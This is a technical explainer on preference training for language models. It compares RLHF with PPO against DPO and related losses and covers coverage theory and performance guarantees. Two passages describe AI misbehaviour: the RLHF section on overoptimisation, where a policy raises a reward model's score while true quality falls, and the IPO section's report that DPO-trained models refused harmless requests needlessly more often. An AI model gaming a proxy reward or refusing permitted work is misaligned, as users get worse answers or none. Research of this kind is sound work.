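# Preference learning without a reward model: how it differs from standard RLHF and what it guarantees

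## What does standard RLHF do, and what does a performance guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which response is better. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a scoring rule but readers can easily tell which of two answers they prefer. In standard RLHF, engineers first fit a separate reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

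Both methods start from a model that can already answer questions, and both penalise large departures from it. How well either can perform therefore depends on that starting model, and much of the theory since 2023 concerns this dependence. The theory describes a language model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *initial policy* is the model before preference training.

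RLHF was once the main way developers trained a model after pre-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) treats preference training as one of three methods that developers now combine, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the three-stage recipe that later work takes as its model. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second stage, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons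 to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and response. The third stage, policy optimisation, needed no new human labels. The fine-tuned model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely, in deliberately small steps.

The team also subtracted a penalty for departing from the supervised model. A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. If training pushes the policy towards other responses, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, link overoptimisation to comparison data that does not cover every response the policy might move to.

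Researchers want to drop the reward model largely for practical reasons. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) objected that RLHF involves training several language models and sampling from the policy throughout, which makes it computationally demanding and often unstable. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that PPO may also need a critic, a further model that predicts future reward. The reward model, often a large language model itself, also has to score each new response. The InstructGPT team kept its reward models to 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

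*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as the advantages of the direct approach. Lambert agrees that it is simpler and notes that leading models are still trained extensively with direct methods, but reports that these methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. The simpler approach may therefore lead to weaker performance, and theory is one way to find out where.

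### One prompt, one decision

Most of the theory treats a prompt and its complete response as a single decision, a setup researchers call a contextual bandit. The prompt comes from a fixed collection, the policy produces a response, one score arrives and the episode ends. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken. Song and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that each new token only extends the text, without outside randomness, so the whole sequence can count as one action. The number of possible actions is then finite but enormous. The simplification does not fit an agent that acts, observes a result and acts again.

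One prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, is enough to show most of the ideas. The initial policy gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the policy almost never gives the best response, C.

Annotators do not report these rewards. They only choose between responses, and the usual assumption about how they choose is the Bradley–Terry model:

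P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. Annotators then prefer B to A with probability 0.73, and C to A with probability 0.88. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt does not change these probabilities. The model also excludes cycles, in which people more often than not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

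To fit a reward model, engineers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one.

Real labels are noisy too. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and labellers judged independently, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.6, so gaps of 1 and 2 are plausible for an example.

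### The objective and its optimum

Given a reward, RLHF seeks the policy π that maximises the KL-regularised objective

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with prompts x from the training distribution and responses y from π. The reference policy π_ref is fixed, and is usually a copy of the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves towards responses that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the price of moving: a large β holds the policy close to the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

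This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by −β. Maximising J_β is now the same as minimising the average, over responses from π, of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which turns the expression into the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Its sum over all responses is Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), and dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy:

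π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity left to minimise is KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical, so π⋆ is the optimum. Any other policy π falls short of the best attainable J_β by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π⋆), averaged over prompts.

The formula reweights the reference policy. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to other responses by e^(1/β). A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Nobody can compute π⋆ this way for a real model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. PPO instead approaches the optimum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

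With three responses, the sum is easy to compute. At β = 1, the weights are 0.60 for A, 0.39 × e ≈ 1.060 for B and 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074 for C. Dividing by their total of 1.734 gives probabilities of about 0.346, 0.611 and 0.043. B is now more likely than A, and C is still rare. At β = 0.25, the factor on C is e⁸, or about 2,981, and the probabilities become 0.012, 0.412 and 0.577.

When β = 1, the average reward of π⋆ is only 0.70, although the best response is worth 2. An algorithm that solves this regularised problem perfectly will still answer C about one time in 23. Results about reaching "the optimal policy" usually refer to the optimum of a regularised problem like this one.

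### What a guarantee states

A performance guarantee is a theorem about the policy π̂ that an algorithm returns. Typically, the theorem is that, under listed assumptions, n comparisons are enough for the suboptimality of π̂ to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suboptimality is how much lower π̂ scores on the objective than a comparison policy, often the best one. The guarantee allows a failure probability of up to δ because the prompts, responses and annotators' choices are random, and an unlucky dataset can mislead any method. Song and colleagues include the KL penalty in the objective, whereas Huang and colleagues count only the true reward.

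Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved an early bound of this type. They assumed that the reward is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and response, and that the data meet a coverage condition. A cautious version of reward fitting, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data represent poorly, then has suboptimality of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Halving the suboptimality takes four times as many comparisons. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra comparisons, since δ enters only through a logarithm.

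They also showed why the theorem has to be about the policy and not just the reward model. For every sample size, there are cases in which fitting the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood and taking the top-scoring response gives an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, even though the estimated reward converges when its error is measured on the kinds of comparison in the data.

The listed assumptions commonly include Bradley–Terry choices, bounded rewards and *realisability*, which means that the model class contains the true reward or the optimal policy. For a language model, the policy class is the set of policies that the architecture can represent with some setting of its weights. If a network could never raise the probability of C above 0.5, it would violate realisability for the target at β = 0.25, and no amount of data would fix that.

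The size of ε also matters. At β = 1, the initial policy is only 0.14 below the optimum in the regularised objective, so an algorithm that returned it unchanged would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.2.

Theorems also differ in which policy they use as the benchmark for π̂. Convergence to the optimum means that the gap between π̂ and the best policy shrinks to zero as the data grow. Competitiveness with a chosen policy is a weaker guarantee that π̂ does nearly as well as that policy, which might be one that always answers B. This can be provable even when the data contain almost nothing about C.

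Convergence to a stationary point means only that the gradient has gone to zero, so training no longer changes the policy. This can happen at a poor policy. Suppose a model gives nearly all its probability to A. In the usual softmax form, the gradient for each response is proportional to that response's current probability, so training barely changes the probabilities of B and C, and the average reward stays near 0 for a long time.

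In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) separate these issues by bounding suboptimality with a sum of three errors. Concentration error arises because the sampled prompts may be unrepresentative. Optimisation error arises because training may stop short of a stationary point, and generalisation error arises because performance on training prompts may not carry over to new ones. Assuming linear rewards and a condition on how well the prompts cover the feature space, they prove that all stationary points have the same value on the training objective, so every local optimum is global. After T steps of gradient ascent, their bound shrinks like T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

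This result is reassuring but narrow. Here n is the number of prompts for which the true reward is available, so the bound excludes the error from learning from human comparisons. The bound also assumes fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a large network normally changes them.

### Coverage, and why ambitious targets are harder

A method can learn only about responses that appear in its comparisons. In the basic theoretical setting, annotators compare pairs of responses from the reference policy. With the probabilities above, only about 20 pairs in every 1,000 contain C, and about 8 of those compare it with B. The data therefore contain a lot of information about A and B but very little about C, the answer that matters most.

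The *sampling policy* is the policy that produced the responses. Theorists often assume that it equals π_ref, but in practice it may be a different model. According to Lambert, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on preferred responses from a Qwen model and rejected responses from a much smaller one. In such cases, the sampling policy should replace π_ref in the measures below.

Coverage is the amount of probability that the sampling or initial policy gives to the responses that another policy favours. Two coefficients measure it, and both are large when coverage is poor:

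- The maximum density ratio of a policy π is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. A single neglected response is enough to make it large.
- The L1 coefficient, C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averages the same ratio over the responses that π itself gives. It equals 1 when π and π_ref coincide and never exceeds the maximum ratio.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Maximum ratio | L1 coefficient |
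|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| π⋆ at β = 1 | 0.346, 0.611, 0.043 | 0.70 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| π⋆ at β = 0.25 | 0.012, 0.412, 0.577 | 1.56 | 58 | 34 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 more than doubles the target's average reward and raises its L1 coefficient about 25-fold. The new target is harder to cover because it puts more weight where the reference policy puts little. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the formula for π⋆ allows the ratio of π⋆ to π_ref to reach about exp(R_max/β), and halving β squares this bound. In the example, the bound at β = 0.25 is 2,981. The actual ratio is far lower only because C has probability 0.01 under π_ref, which limits any policy's ratio to 100.

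A *single-policy coverage guarantee* has a bound that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The bound in an *all-policy coverage guarantee* depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. If the class contains the policy that always answers C, the all-policy L1 coefficient is 100, even when the goal is only to match the policy that always answers B, whose own coefficient is 2.6. When the required number of comparisons is proportional to the coefficient, the all-policy guarantee requires 39 times as many. Song and colleagues also use an intermediate condition, which takes the maximum ratio only over policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. No policy within a divergence of 0.15 can give C a probability much above 0.10, so the relevant ratio falls from 100 to about 10.

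Huang and colleagues provide a model of the single-policy kind, for a modified version of DPO. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with β set to suit the comparison policy π, the gap in true reward between π and π̂ is at most a constant times

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V_max limits the range of the scores those policies imply. The comparison policy affects the bound only through C^π. Matching the β = 0.25 target instead of the β = 1 target therefore takes about 25 times as many comparisons for the same ε, other things being equal. The bound shows which quantities determine how much data is needed. Of these, the choice of initial policy controls coverage. The bound is not much use for predicting the size of an actual dataset. With rewards from 0 to 2, the exponential factor is already about 55, and n has to grow with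 its square, so that factor alone would multiply the number of comparisons required by about 3,000.

Coverage depends on the target policy, so it differs from the average quality of responses, which is what people often mean when they call an initial policy good. Imagine a second model that gives A, B and C probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Its average reward is 0.30, against 0.41 for the original, so a user would find it worse. But it is a better starting point for learning to always answer C, because its coefficient for that policy is 10 instead of 100, and 19% of its response pairs include C. If the target is to always answer B, the second model is a worse starting point, with a coefficient of 10 against the original's 2.6.

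In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with a different average, a model's overall fit to its training distribution. In a graph-reasoning task, fit improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They tested the models with Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When N was large, coverage predicted success better than fit did. They also proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work.

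In the three-response example, a hundred draws from the original policy include C with probability 0.63, and ten draws from the second model have a slightly higher chance of including it. But best-of-N uses a known reward, so it only has to pick out C once it appears. Chen and colleagues say that methods that must change the policy itself probably need some form of coverage too, but that this need is less well understood.

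## How does DPO train a policy without a reward model?

The formula for π⋆ gives the optimal policy for a given reward. DPO inverts it to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. A policy that implies the wrong reward also mispredicts annotators' choices, so DPO can train the policy directly on the choices they recorded.

### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective:

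π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

For a known policy, the log-ratio is easy to compute, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The other term, β log Z(x), is out of reach for a real model. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. When the expression for r goes into that model, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

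P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π⋆(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π⋆(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

Nobody knows π⋆, so DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the model's weights, and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. The loss is the average over the data of

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the reward network's output replaced by the *implicit reward*, r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is positive for responses that are more likely than under the reference policy and negative for those that are less likely. The same cancellation works for rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry. Some other direct methods, such as IPO, keep the log-ratios but apply a different loss to them.

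In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the implicit rewards of π⋆ are as follows.

| Response | π_ref | π⋆ | log(π⋆/π_ref) | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.012 | −3.95 | −0.986 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.412 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.577 | 4.05 | 1.014 | 2 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z, which is 0.986 for this prompt. C's reward is 1 higher than B's on both scales, so both give a 73% probability that annotators choose C over B.

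### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss is the average over the data of

−β · σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The σ factor in the gradient weights each pair by the probability, according to the current implicit reward, that the annotator would have made the opposite choice. Training normally starts at π_θ = π_ref, where every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Later, a pair that the implicit reward ranks correctly with a gap of 2 has weight 0.12, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has weight 0.88.

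The weight also determines where training stops. Annotators choose C over B in 73% of comparisons and B over C in the other 27%. At π⋆, the comparisons that C wins have weight 0.27 and those it loses have weight 0.73, so the total push is the same in both directions. If the gap grew wider, C's losses would outweigh its wins and the gap would narrow again.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without this weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model produced long strings of a single repeated word. The log-probability of a rejected response can fall without limit, so training can always improve an unweighted objective by lowering that log-probability further.

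DPO also avoids the slowdown that rare responses cause in reinforcement learning. If a softmax policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, a comparison in which response C beats response B raises C's score and lowers B's by the same amount, however unlikely C currently is. This helps only with responses in the dataset.

### What DPO drops and what it keeps

PPO training requires four networks in GPU memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network, or critic (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025, *PILAF*). DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. It also trains on recorded responses without generating new ones, running each response through both models and adding up the token log-probabilities.

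| Component | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network | Fitted to comparisons, then scores new responses | Dropped |
| Value network | Predicts future reward | Dropped |
| Sampling during training | New responses throughout | Dropped |
| Bradley–Terry model | Used to fit the reward network | Used to fit the policy |
| Reference policy | Appears in the KL penalty | Appears in every log-ratio |
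| β | Price of moving away from π_ref | Scale of the implicit reward |

DPO doesn't need a value network, but this is less distinctive than it was in 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists several newer reinforcement learning algorithms, including RLOO and GRPO, that don't need one either. Unlike those algorithms, DPO also avoids the reward network and the sampling.

The choice of β matters as much as before. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, compared with about 7 at 0.5.

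The reference policy can be harder to obtain when another model generated the comparisons. For a dialogue dataset whose source model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used the result as π_ref, to bring it closer to the data. The derivation holds regardless of where the pairs come from.

### In what sense DPO still learns a reward

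The subtitle of the DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone with the trained policy and the reference policy can compute r̂_θ for new responses and rank candidates by it, as with an ordinary reward model.

DPO removes the separate search for a policy that does well on this reward because, as Feng and colleagues note, any policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. Substituting r̂_θ into the formula for the optimal policy gives π_ref · exp(r̂_θ/β) = π_ref · (π_θ/π_ref) = π_θ. The result already sums to one, so Z(x) = 1 and no further normalisation is needed. DPO therefore fits a reward and finds its optimal policy in the same operation. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as condensing a two-step process into a single objective.

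A model can have an accurate implicit reward and still be a poor generator. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to tell Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start) from other orderings of the points. Its implicit reward picked the correct cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the same model generated no correct cycles when asked to, even for graphs in the training set. They proved that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), so a probability that starts out tiny can stay tiny.

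Implicit and explicit rewards can also differ on responses outside the training data. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the text, which tends to reflect meaning, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of specific tokens. In a controlled test with four small models, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds to favour responses agreeing with a statement over responses disagreeing with it. Both were perfect on the original wording. The explicit models were also perfect on paraphrases, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance, because raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the probability of others.

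That test used only four hand-written responses of each kind, so it shows the mechanism in an extreme form. In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and a standard chat dataset, explicit rewards again did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the evaluation moved from chat to mathematics and code. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same loss can therefore score new text differently.

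### The equivalence claim and its conditions

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". This claim rests on a theorem about which rewards a policy can express. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. If β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, and this π is the optimal policy for the whole class.

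Log-ratios can therefore represent any Bradley–Terry preferences without a reward network, as long as π can be any policy. The theorem does not cover training a particular network on a finite dataset.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same solutions under three assumptions: the reward models and the policies' implicit rewards form the same set of functions, optimisation is exact, and the policies that best fit the data lie within the policy class. The result holds however few comparisons there are and however poorly they cover the possible responses.

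This may sound stronger than it is. With poor data, the two methods share their mistakes. Matching RLHF is one thing, and reaching the policy that is optimal for the true reward is another. For DPO to reach π⋆, all of the following must hold:

- The policy class is unrestricted, or at least contains π⋆.
- Training finds the minimum of the loss.
- Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there are enough comparisons to determine the reward gaps.
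- The implicit reward is correct for every response, up to a constant for each prompt, and not just on average over the data.

DPO and standard RLHF can give different results when the model classes are restricted, a case that *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which exactly minimising the DPO loss lowers the expected reward.

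The optimisation condition can fail for either method. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. If both methods had solved the same problem exactly, they would have achieved the same reward at each KL level, so at least some of the gap arose because PPO did not find the optimum. The experiment used GPT-2-large and PPO implementations from 2023, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

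DPO and RLHF return the same policy if they use the same β, even when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, because both fit the same likelihood to the same choices. But they need the assumption to reach the right policy. In the setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), where annotators do not share a single reward, the policy they return generally differs from the one that would maximise the annotators' average utility.

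Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that π⋆ must also give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The running example suggests that this condition is unnecessary. At β = 1, π⋆ gives B a probability of 0.611 and C only 0.043, although annotators prefer C. The implicit rewards are still 0.45 for B and 1.45 for C, and their gap of 1 correctly predicts that C wins 73% of comparisons. The expected DPO loss is lowest at exactly this policy. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as pushing the preferred response ever further ahead of its starting point. That would happen if the same response won every time, but under Bradley–Terry C sometimes loses, and those comparisons stop the increase.

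Their paper notes that under both DPO and RLHF, the regularised optimum can favour a worse response if the reference policy strongly favours it. In the example, C overtakes B only once β falls below about 0.27. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has started to give the answer people prefer.

### Why training delivers accuracy only on average

Accuracy on every response is the hardest condition to meet. It would follow from the other conditions if unlimited comparisons covered every response. With a finite dataset, training can leave large errors on rare responses, because the loss is an average over sampled comparisons and a response that makes up 1% of the data has only a small influence on it. A held-out test set from the same source can miss these errors for the same reason. Song and colleagues call accuracy on every response unrealistic, and regard a small average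 error on the data distribution as the best one can expect from supervised learning.

A small average error in the implicit reward still allows large errors on rare responses. If the average squared error is ε, the error on a response with probability p in the data can be as large as √(ε/p). With ε = 0.01, the error can reach 1 for a response with probability 0.01 and 100 for one with probability one in a million, and nearly all possible responses to a prompt are far rarer than that.

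Errors of this kind can change the policy greatly. With 1,000 pairs from π_ref, about 470 compare A with B, which is enough to estimate the reward gap between them to within roughly 0.1. Only about 20 informative pairs involve C, so the standard error of its reward is roughly 0.6. An error of that size adds less than 0.004 to the average squared error, but at β = 0.25 it multiplies or divides C's odds by 11. The policy should give C a probability of 0.577, but it gives 0.11 if the fitted reward is too low by 0.6 and 0.94 if it is too high by the same amount.

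An explicit reward model with the same error would lead to the same policy if the optimisation that followed were exact. Feng and colleagues identify the underlying mismatch in both methods. The likelihood weights errors by how often responses appear in the data, while the trained policy's performance depends on errors in the responses it moves towards.

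## Which other losses learn directly from comparisons?

Most direct methods score a comparison by how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one:

h = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), the logistic loss from binary classification. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that other classification losses can replace it, with the squared loss giving IPO and the hinge loss giving SLiC-HF. KTO changes the kind of feedback instead, while SimPO and ORPO remove the reference policy.

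### IPO: a finite target for every comparison

DPO settles at a finite gap between two responses only if each of them sometimes loses. If B beats A in every comparison, −log σ(βh) keeps falling as the gap h grows and never reaches a minimum. Changing β changes how quickly the loss falls, but any positive β still pushes A's probability towards zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, used this case to show that DPO's KL regularisation weakens as preferences become more certain and has no effect when they are deterministic.

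Small samples of comparisons are often unanimous even though people rarely are. If people prefer B to A 80% of the time, three independent comparisons all favour B with probability 0.51, and a single comparison is always unanimous. DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero, however large β is. When Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a policy that chose among three responses, with one comparison per pair, it converged to always giving the top-ranked response at every β they tried.

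When one response wins every comparison, the data imply an infinite reward gap, which is a problem for a separate reward model as well as for DPO. Azar et al. (2023) argue that standard RLHF suffers less in practice because regularised reward models underfit such data, so the policy optimises a finite reward. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so engineers have to rely on other safeguards, such as stopping training early.

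IPO replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that annotators prefer a response to one drawn from the sampling policy. Maximising the average win rate minus β times the KL divergence gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(w(x, y)/β), where w is the win rate. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most e^(1/β). Every response has a win rate even if preferences form a cycle, so IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. An online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, one of the game-based methods for inconsistent preferences, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

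The IPO training loss is the average over the data of

(h − 1/(2β))².

The target is 1/(2β) because each comparison counts in both orders. The target is 1/β with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, where h also changes sign. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² is lowest at 1/(2β), halfway between the two targets. A single win for B over A therefore has a limited effect. At β = 0.25 the target is 2, so B's odds against A rise from 0.65 to 4.8. If h goes beyond the target, the loss increases, which pushes h back down.

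This protection changes what the method optimises. In the three-response example, the win rates of A, B and C against π_ref are 0.41, 0.64 and 0.82. At β = 0.25, IPO's optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.37, 0.60 and 0.03, compared with 0.01, 0.41 and 0.58 for DPO. At the same β, IPO stays much closer to the reference policy than DPO does, which complicates experimental comparisons between them.

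In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight families of open models on safety comparisons. IPO kept the models helpful and willing to answer harmless requests, but made them only slightly safer. DPO made them much safer, but they also refused needlessly more often and gave worse answers. Both methods used their published default settings, so some of this difference may come from how far each setting let the model move from its starting point.

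Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also proved that IPO's expected loss has a single minimum, at the optimal policy for the win-rate objective. The proof assumes that the sampling policy can produce every response that π_ref can, and IPO can fail when the data leave some of them out. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that even a perfect fit to the recorded comparisons determines only the ratios between response probabilities. If the data compare only A with B, a policy could halve both of their probabilities and give C the remaining probability of 0.505 without changing the IPO or DPO loss.

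### Hinge losses, single labels and no reference policy

SLiC-HF appeared at about the same time as DPO. For each comparison, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimise

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x).

Once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other's by δ, the hinge term is zero and stops pushing the two apart. The other term, an ordinary supervised loss on a target answer y_ref, keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model without a second copy of the model in memory. Other researchers add a similar supervised term to DPO to protect against gaps in the data.

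The evidence for training SLiC-HF directly on human comparisons is weak. On a Reddit summarisation task, a 770-million-parameter model trained this way beat human-written summaries 83% of the time, up from 45% after supervised fine-tuning. However, a ranking model judged the summaries, which kept getting longer during training. Human raters assessed only variants of the method that generated new summaries and labelled them with a separate 11-billion-parameter model. SLiC-HF performed about as well as a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model when the labeller was a reward model, and raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34% when it was a ranking model, though the two methods were similar after controlling for length.

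KTO works without pairs. Annotators label each response good or bad, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, minimise the average of λ_y − v(x, y), where

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response, and λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one.

Here r is the log-ratio log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), z₀ is the KL divergence of the current policy from π_ref, and λ_y is the weight, λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. Training pushes r above the baseline z₀ for good responses and below it for bad ones, with less effect when r is already far from z₀.

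KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its labels came from splitting each comparison into one good response and one bad one. This is surprising because splitting discards which responses were compared with each other. In another test, a simplified offline form of PPO, with rewards of only +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single loss of this kind is best in every setting.

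SimPO drops π_ref and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward. Its loss is the average over the data of

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive margin. In DPO, a response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely one, as C is against B at β = 1. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this mismatch as common in DPO. SimPO's reward follows the model's own per-token probabilities, and *MDPO* (2025) explains the division by length as a guard against long, low-quality responses.

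The margin γ shifts the logistic curve but, unlike IPO's target, does not give a one-sided comparison a finite optimum. *SimPO* (2024) reports consistently better results than existing methods. Dropping the reference model also saves memory, though the paper notes that DPO could save as much by computing the reference probabilities separately.

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. It adds −λ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x)) to the supervised loss on the preferred response. The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. *ORPO* (2024) reports that a reward model scored the method's outputs higher than those of RLHF at every model size tested.

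### What a small loss guarantees

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure a policy's accuracy by how often it has shifted the odds towards the response that annotators prefer. If the policy's expected logistic loss is within ε of the lowest possible, its accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible. With ε = 0.01, accuracy can therefore be up to 14 percentage points below the best possible. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the generated responses had improved, since both responses in a pair can lose probability to a worse one.

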